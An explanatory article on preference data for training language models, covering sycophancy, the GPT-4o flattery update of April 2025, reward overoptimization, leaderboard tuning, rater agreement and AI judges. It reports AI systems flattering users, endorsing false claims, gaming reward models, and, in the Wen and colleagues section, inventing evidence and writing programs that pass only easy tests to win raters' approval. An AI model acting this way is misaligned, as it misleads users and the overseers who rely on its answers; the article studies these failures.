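Counting all agreement as sycophancy overstates the problem, because the user may be right. If a tenant correctly writes that the landlord has to repair the heating, a good answer agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table compares the preferred answer with the other one in three datasets.

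| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the two answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which Meta designed to cover diverse values. The last column covers cases where the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In those cases, Arena's voters clearly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured pushback.

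The datasets differ in their voters, prompts and instructions, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters most. It does count against the idea that people simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a subtler risk: if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but the model may still learn that raters prefer agreement in general.

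#### How training strengthens or weakens it

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement with a false claim if answers that agree with it score higher on average than answers that correct it, and reduces agreement if the corrections score higher. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

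They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they produced 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during training, while selecting the best of several answers reduced others.

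The habit also has sources other than people's comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, even base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Base models must have picked this up from ordinary text, since nobody had yet judged their answers.

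Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when they replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could measure mostly kept their answer, while every later version abandoned it more often than its base did. The increase began at supervised fine-tuning, before any preference stage. In the Tülu 3 series, the version after supervised fine-tuning gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem, but in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage. The same kind of training on comparisons can therefore make a model give in more or less often, depending on the rest of its training. The tests were multiple-choice and used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that did not reason before answering.

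Sycophancy remains common in newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the main chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more points in favour of a user's initial leaning than against it, with no trend over time. Larger models may be less sycophantic in some cases. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), larger Qwen 3 models gave in much less on medical questions than smaller ones, but Llama models of similar sizes did worse.

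#### Corrections for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model agree with false claims more often than it did before. If every agreeing answer scored 0.5 more than every correction, the penalty would be 0.5. They did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The method needs a program that reliably recognises agreement with a false claim. Such agreement is hard to recognise when a user only implies the claim, and training may lead the model to use wordings that the program misses.

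Fein and colleagues' method of subtracting a pattern from the reward model worked for length but did not work well for sycophancy. Agreement apparently depends too much on context for one simple pattern to capture it.

Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem either. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges instructed to emphasise values like supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down.

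Developers could also change who judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy grows when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour the answer that shares it. If they are right, votes from chatbot users and arena visitors carry more of this bias than judgements by contractors who read other people's prompts. None of these studies tested the idea directly.

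### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product came from OpenAI. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

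The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, so OpenAI had reason to expect the reward to help, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and general behaviour, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model while everyone else kept the old one, and those users seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not among the things they were checking for, and no automated test measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions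 and the test results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

The A/B test could hardly have shown whether the model was too flattering, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will become more flattering and then do well on a test that counts them. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model corrected a user's mistake. The only independent evidence OpenAI had was the testers' unease.

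By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, not just the thumbs data, may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. They included new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a related effect across 14 models, where placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.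 OpenAI published no test of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change in behavior that reward caused.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because it had relied too much on their immediate reactions. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click, because a person who gets bad advice about a landlord may find out only months later, if at all.

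### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if raters had no taste for length or flattery, a reward model would still make some mistakes, and harder optimisation makes those mistakes matter more. Suppose one in 1,000 answers contains a meaningless phrase that the reward model scores above everything else. If a developer generates four answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, there is only a 0.4% chance that it contains the phrase. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Choosing from more answers gives better results at first, but later the developer mostly gets answers containing the phrase, while the average score keeps rising.

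In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models to score well on those, and checked the results against the gold scores. As optimisation moved a language model further from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, an effect they call overoptimization.

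For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on such things as the size of the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.00 |

In this example the developer should stop at a KL divergence of about 7, because going on to 55 would undo the whole gain. Real developers have no gold score. They see only their own reward model's score, which may still be rising at that point, so they have to ask people again or use another independent test. Meta's reward models, for example, rated Llama 2 more favourably against ChatGPT than people did.

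DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

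The KL penalty and fresh comparisons help limit overoptimization. Researchers have also tried to make reward models harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) splits the score into a few separate factors that can't be negative, and reports that this substantially reduces overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the overoptimization curve changes with the number of comparisons, so a developer can't calculate how many votes would make a given amount of training safe.

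### A reward that spread beyond its setting

A reward can also change behaviour in situations where the developers never applied it. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The models used such creatures in metaphors, and later versions did so even more.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI had used a special reward to train this playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

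OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as the model mentioned goblins more often under those instructions, its mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. Some of the model's answers probably also went into later training as examples to imitate, which would have reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

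OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding product.

The goblins show that a model can carry a rewarded habit into other conversations. They are not evidence that raters misled the model, because OpenAI does not say that the reward came from people's comparisons. But a habit learned from people's votes could spread the same way, since all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters. If people like jokes in casual chats and vote for them, the model may also start putting jokes in letters it writes to landlords.

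### Whose votes count

Most public votes come from people who chose to take part. Arena's visitors enjoy trying out chatbots or need a free one, and many compar:IA visitors are students. Their tastes may differ from those of the much larger group who will use the finished model, and collecting more votes from the same visitors won't correct that.

Researchers have tried to recruit a broader range of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains judgements by 1,500 people, who came from 75 countries according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Participants first described their background and how they wanted AI to behave, then had conversations on subjects they chose. They rated the opening answers of up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. An anonymous number links each rating to the person's profile, so researchers can see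 who disagrees with whom.

PRISM also has samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. But everyone in the dataset spoke English and worked through a crowdsourcing service, and people who do paid tasks online may use chatbots differently from others of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

Meta's Community Alignment is more multilingual, with two thirds of its comparisons in languages other than English, including Hindi, Portuguese, Italian and French (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers measure disagreement about the same question. The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can learn more about each person's taste.

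Recruiting different people does not help much if they all have to choose between similar answers. Language models tend to answer a question in much the same way each time. If a model writes four versions of a letter to a landlord and all of them are friendly, someone who wants a formal letter cannot choose one. The Community Alignment team therefore generated deliberately varied sets of answers, and found that models could learn a wider range of preferences from them.

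A representative group of raters can still prefer longer answers or miss factual errors. Better sampling makes the votes reflect the public's preferences more accurately, but developers still need to check whether the preferred answers are correct.

### Tuning models to win votes

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so companies have a reason to build models that its visitors will vote for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena made this easier for certain developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, by letting them test many versions privately at the same time. Arena did not require them to publish every version they tested, and there was no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

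Private testing can raise a company's rating even if all the versions it tests are equally good. Suppose it tests ten, and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points in either direction. The luckiest version will typically score about 15 points too high, and the company can release that one. If the versions do differ, the company also learns which style visitors like best.

Access to votes and prompts was unequal too. Companies with proprietary models received 61.4% of all the data, according to the same study. Its researchers estimated that training on Arena's data can significantly improve a model's ranking. They consider this estimate conservative because some companies also have private data from their own tests. Such a gain misleads readers who take the ranking as a measure of general ability.

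Arena's organisers defend sharing data by saying that it helps companies build models people prefer. That defence is reasonable if votes mostly reflect how useful the answers are, but Arena's own analyses of length, emoji and tone suggest that votes also reflect style.

Llama 4 made the issue widely known in April 2025. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Maverick model on Arena that differed from the one it released. In Arena's *Sentiment Control* analysis, this experimental version was one of the models that lost rank after corrections for formatting, tone and emoji, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Part of the experimental version's success evidently came from style. This mattered more because developers could not download the version people had voted on.

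Voters can also distort a ranking on purpose. A coordinated group may vote for one company's models regardless of the answers, which can also distort any model trained on those votes. An arena can make this harder by hiding models' names until after the vote, choosing the pairs itself, limiting each visitor's influence, and discarding votes that look automated or follow improbable patterns. These measures work best against a few people who vote very often, since a large group whose members each cast a few votes is much harder to tell apart from ordinary visitors.

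## Which judgements need no expertise, and which have passed to specialists and machines

A tenant who cannot program can tell whether a chatbot's letter to the landlord is clear, whether it sounds rude, and whether it says that the heating is broken and not just noisy. The tenant can judge these things as an ordinary reader. But a clear and polite letter can still be wrong about how long the law gives the landlord to repair the heating, and the tenant can't tell that just from how it reads.

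Lay raters say they mostly judge substance, at least when told to. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had raters explain their choices in writing and used a language model to sort the explanations. About 90% mentioned helpfulness, correctness, clarity or a similar quality, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned how closely an answer echoed the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their guidelines, which told raters to focus on substance. But people don't always know what swayed them, and a rater who liked an answer's friendly tone may sincerely call the answer helpful.

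People are also good judges of their own language. For the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later dataset, Wang and colleagues required fluency instead of a degree or work experience. Raters compared answers in 13 languages and marked down any written in the wrong language. A French speaker will notice a stiff phrase that most English-speaking programmers would miss, and the French arena compar:IA depends on its users' ability to do this.

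Fluency doesn't guarantee careful judgement, though. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. Native English speakers recruited online were right about 69% of the time, whether or not they called themselves experts in English. Local students with expertise in English, which was their second language, scored 80.8%. The online workers may have misunderstood what counted as expertise or paid less attention.

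### Design Arena

Lay people can also judge things they can try out. On Design Arena, a website launched in 2025, visitors ask for a web page, a game or an image and compare what different models make. They look at the page and click the buttons to see whether everything works, without reading the code. Anyone can spot white text on a white background, a mistake that models able to pass bar exams still make, according to the founders' profile at Y Combinator, a programme for new companies.

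In the tournament that Design Arena's *Methodology* describes, four randomly chosen models answer the same prompt with their names hidden. The visitor compares design A with B and C with D, then the two winners with each other, then the two losers. These four votes settle first and last place, and a fifth settles second and third. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and converts the results to a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Because each completed tournament yields five votes on one prompt, a million votes may represent only about 200,000 requests.

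Intelligence, the company behind the site, makes money from these choices. *Proving AI in the Real World*, an August 2026 announcement by Index Ventures, reports that Design Arena has 5.5 million users and that annualised revenue grew from $5 million to $60 million in six months, with a team of ten. Index Ventures owns part of the company, so these figures are not independent. Google tested Gemini 3 on Design Arena before launching it, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab have used the site to evaluate models.

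The votes seem to be used for both evaluating models and training them. Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian news report *Стартап Design Arena привлёк $7,9 млн*, says that the company sells data on people's preferences to developers. Because visitors sign in, the company can track how tastes change in different countries, and this data can be used for training. The report gives the same revenue and a slightly lower count of 5.3 million users. It does not name any model trained on the votes.

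Design Arena's competitors include Arena, whose own web design contest had collected about 492,000 votes on 106 models by mid-2026, according to Sacra. Another comparison site, Yupp, closed despite having raised $33 million and having more than 1.3 million users, according to the same Russian report. These sites' products are worth little if bots cast the votes. In *Launch HN*, Design Arena's co-founder Grace Li, posting as grace77, warned visitors that they might have to prove they were human.

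People can keep choosing between designs even after models overtake human designers. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses blind votes to rank designs made for real clients' briefs, including reference designs made by people. An unreleased model called Gestalt won 90% of its comparisons, the human designs won 74% and Claude Fable 5.2 won 73%. Voters could prefer Gestalt's designs without being able to produce equally good ones themselves.

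### What 65% or 75% agreement means

Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time, so 65% agreement is only 15 points above chance. Raters could reach 65% by seeing the same clear difference in 30% of pairs and guessing on the rest, because half of their guesses would match (30 + 35 = 65). By the same calculation, raters who agree 75% of the time may share a view on only half the pairs.

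It could also mean that one answer is always better and raters sometimes fail to notice. Two raters who each independently pick the better answer 77% of the time agree on about 65% of pairs (0.77² + 0.23²). Each has to be right about 85% of the time for them to agree on 75%.

Whether a developer should buy several votes on each pair depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If raters are guessing because the answers are equally good, nine votes are no more useful than one. If each rater is right 77% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right about 87% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right over 96% of the time.

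In food tasting, individuals agree only weakly with the group, but the group's average opinion is fairly stable. *TasteBench* (2026) covers 627 untrained tasters who rated products in the same category. The median taster ranked a pair of products in the same order as the average of the other tasters 65% of the time, and a quarter of tasters did no better than chance. When the researchers split the panel in half and compared the two average rankings, the reliability was 0.825.

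Agreement on written answers is in a similar range. For *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), two of the researchers each judged 204 pairs of tutoring answers. The table shows their result alongside those for the food tasting and OpenAI's summaries from 2020.

| What people judged | Whose choices were compared | Agreement |
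|---|---|---|
| Foods (*TasteBench*) | One taster and the average of the others | 65% |
| Summaries of news articles (Stiennon and colleagues) | Raters with one another | 67% |
| Tutoring answers (Puech and colleagues) | Two researchers | 70% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | Contractors and researchers | 77% |

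Some projects instead report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, agreement of 65% gives a kappa of 0.30 and agreement of 75% gives 0.50. For scales with several steps, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than a one-step difference.

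Published kappas for agreement between raters vary widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.389 for preferences calculated from the ratings in HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced that dataset, reports 0.706 for helpfulness ratings, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890.

Part of the difference comes from filtering. Both HelpSteer projects collected up to five judgements of each item and kept the three that agreed most closely. The HelpSteer2 vendor also removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, and Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which even the three closest judgements were far apart. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree most closely always gives perfect agreement, even though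 everyone chose at random. The HelpSteer scales have more than two steps, so this selection raises agreement less there.

A high kappa after filtering therefore shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but people may still have found it hard to agree. Filtering removes careless votes, which helps training, but it can also remove honest differences in taste. How strongly raters prefer one answer may also depend on the company that manages them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI's raters, who labelled three parts of the dataset, mostly called one answer clearly better, while Translated's raters, who labelled the multilingual part, gave more cautious judgements. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, though easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference.

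### When wrong answers look right

Raters can judge an answer by trying it out when its faults are visible. But a program can handle every input a rater tries and fail on the next one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on the approval of people who can't check everything, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

One study used two tasks with known correct results. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a short Python program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests.

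The raters were capable. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were computing or engineering students with Python experience. The raters earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too little human data on programs, so they imitated the raters instead. In a pilot study, people typically ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. New raters then judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

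| | Reading, trained on similar judgements | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They did make an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

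The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model's programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from the model before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet its error was easy to find.

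When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding answers that looked correct to a hurried rater, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has weaknesses. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and the reading model was built on Llama 2, which normally handles at most 4,096 tokens, less than the length of the average passage. Unless the researchers extended that limit, the model could not have processed a typical passage in full, and training would have rewarded it more for arguing well than for finding the right answer. The reward in the programming task also came from a rule that imitated raters rather than real votes.

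Later studies support parts of the explanation. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour confident wrong answers, which could teach a language model to sound sure of itself. Liu and colleagues found that people's judgements were much more useful when they had search engines and other tools, so providing such tools may be a remedy.

### Specialist raters

Developers can also hire people who know the subject. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for questions about science and mathematics, and software engineering work experience for questions about code. Together with the fluent speakers, these groups supplied 54% of the 40,476 pairs. All raters could search the web but were not allowed to use language models. Those judging code also checked whether a program had enough comments and followed the usual style, which helps other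 programmers read it.

The specialists agreed closely with each other, with kappas of 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code. But general raters reached 0.896 on general questions, so these figures don't show that specialists judge more reliably. Wang and colleagues did not have general raters judge the specialists' pairs, which would have shown how often expertise changes the verdict. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models. This is evidence that the companies value such data, but it doesn't show how much the data improves a model.

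Other research often assumes that lay people will do worse than experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tests models in specialised fields and compares them only with experts, because crowdworkers might not do the work well enough. The assumption is reasonable for contracts or symptoms, which take training to interpret.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, including a professor who had led hundreds of workshops on the subject, each made 1,050 judgements of conversations. They mostly agreed, but their disagreements seemed reasonable, so the researchers judged crowdworkers and language models against the median of the three verdicts rather than treating any one expert's as the truth.

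A rater's confidence is also a poor guide to experience. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), 48 experts, most of them associate or full professors, and 174 junior raters assessed research ideas. The experts rated their own confidence at 3.50 out of 5 and the juniors rated theirs at 3.46, although the juniors were less familiar with the subjects. A developer who wants expert judgement has to check raters' qualifications or test raters on questions with known answers.

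#### What companies pay people to judge

InstructGPT's contractors in 2022 could generally skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. Models have since improved, and many of their remaining mistakes are in difficult material, so developers have to pay people who can recognise those mistakes. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Besides comparisons, developers mainly buy prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Most contracts are private, so it is hard to say how far paid work has moved from generalists to specialists.

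Generalists still do some of this work. OpenAI's Project Lily employs people to judge how warm and natural ChatGPT sounds, which takes no degree. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. When contractors do this, the company pays much more for a language model's judgement than it would by using the model directly.

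### AI judges

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with a question, two answers and a standard, such as "choose the clearer answer". The model outputs A or B. Developers can use these choices as they would human votes, to train a reward model, to make pairs for DPO or to compare finished models. Lambert says that many new teams use no human data because collecting it well can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

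#### Agreement with people

AI judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Puech and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, play students with different tastes and choose between tutors' answers. Across 204 pairs of answers, the model agreed with one researcher on 74.0% and with another on 73.0%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. The average difference of 3.9 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +10.0. The researchers were also guessing what an imaginary student would like, which is harder than choosing for oneself.

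A second AI judge, from another company, agreed with the researchers as often as the first did. But the two AI judges agreed with each other on 81.4% of pairs, more often than either agreed with the researchers. They seem to share habits of judgement that the researchers lack, so a second AI judge gives a developer less of an independent check than a judge without those habits would.

#### Cost

Judgements by a language model can be very cheap. In the same project, another model rated how well six teaching styles suited each question, at a cost of about $0.03 per 1,000 questions. It read only the question and short descriptions of the styles, so comparing two full answers would cost more. By comparison, Wen and colleagues paid human readers $1.50 for a wrong verdict and $3 for a correct one, or $1,500 to $3,000 per 1,000 verdicts.

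#### Biases

An AI judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers and on which one is labelled A or B. Puech and colleagues therefore asked about every pair four times, covering both orders and both labellings, and averaged the results as log-odds. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, their average is about 0.42, and the corrected probability is about 60%. Human raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* needed little such correction, since their average preference for one position was only 0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3.

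Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove other biases. GPT-4 favours its own answers, and those of models trained to write like it, according to Wang and colleagues. If developers use its judgements for training, they may reward other models for resembling GPT-4. GPT-4 also chose correctly in only 86.0% of RewardBench comparisons, well below the score of the best reward models trained on careful human judgements. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

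The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, using experts' judgements as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B approved nearly everything, so it recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 53%, barely above chance, to 65%.

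### Automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a program can often test whether an answer is correct, so developers no longer need people to judge that. The program can test millions of answers for little money, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result. This is attractive because, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, models learned the tasks when the reward depended on true correctness but learned to persuade when it depended on approval.

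Developers can also use such checks to make comparisons without raters. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. For instructions about form, a developer can ask a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with g, then repeat the request without that condition. In the training data, both poems appear under the prompt that includes the condition, the first as the preferred answer and the second as the rejected one. In Lambert's example, the poem that met the condition was also the better one, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

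An automatic check covers only what its author thought to test. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed an automatic check of two easy tests per problem, while the full set averaged 34, and the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests. Replacing a rater with a program therefore helps only if the program checks more than the rater would. Such tests also don't measure whether people can read the code, and the trained model's faulty programs were more tangled than the earlier model's.

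Developers still need some kind of judge for tasks that have no correct answer. NVIDIA advises users of its comparison software to collect human votes on questions such as which of two captions reads better, and to use automatic scoring when outputs can be checked against a known answer.

### Research proposals as a hard case

Some judgements, such as which of two research projects deserves a year of work, are hard even for specialists, and no program can check them at the time they are made. The right answer may become clear only after someone has done the research, if at all.

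In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can make such choices about AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what question each of 93 proposals written by people might answer. The model then wrote new proposals for these and other questions. Experienced researchers scored the new proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two separate pairs worked on each question, so that one pair's verdicts could be checked against the other's.

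Before the discussions, the researchers' agreement was an estimated 53%, hardly better than chance. It rose to 68% for verdicts that they reached after discussion and held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, for which the estimated agreement was 77%.

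That estimate mixes different researchers' scores, because the researcher who scored one proposal may not have scored the other. For the 50 pairs of proposals where a single researcher from the opposing pair had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply to relatively clear cases, since the filtering had removed the close ones.

The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested many models, so even the best score is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at other work, scored close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each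 one answered it.

With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers. Until one does, a developer who lets a model choose between proposals risks training on labels that match the experts' choices at a rate close to chance.

The researchers' own labels can also be wrong, because they record what experienced people believed about projects that nobody had carried out. If the experts share a mistaken view, a model that matched them perfectly would repeat the mistake, and a model with better judgement would score lower.

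### What people still supply

People write many of the prompts that models train on, and if no prompt covers a subject, no judge or automatic check can make up for that. Specialists also write problems that the best models can't yet solve, and for mathematics or code they have to include the solution or the tests.

People also set the standards that AI judges apply. They decide whether a good answer should be brief or thorough, write that into the judge's prompt, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Puech and colleagues needed only 204 pairs for this comparison, and the judge could then label a much larger collection. The sample has to include bad answers and difficult cases, because a judge may approve nearly every weak proposal, as the Llama model did. A few people can influence a very large number of training examples, so their mistakes matter more than those of someone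 who casts a single vote.

People still judge the answers to many questions themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and originality no program can verify. An AI judge can predict what readers will like, but somebody has to ask readers now and then to check its predictions. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows what share of the judgements used for the latest models comes from people rather than AI.
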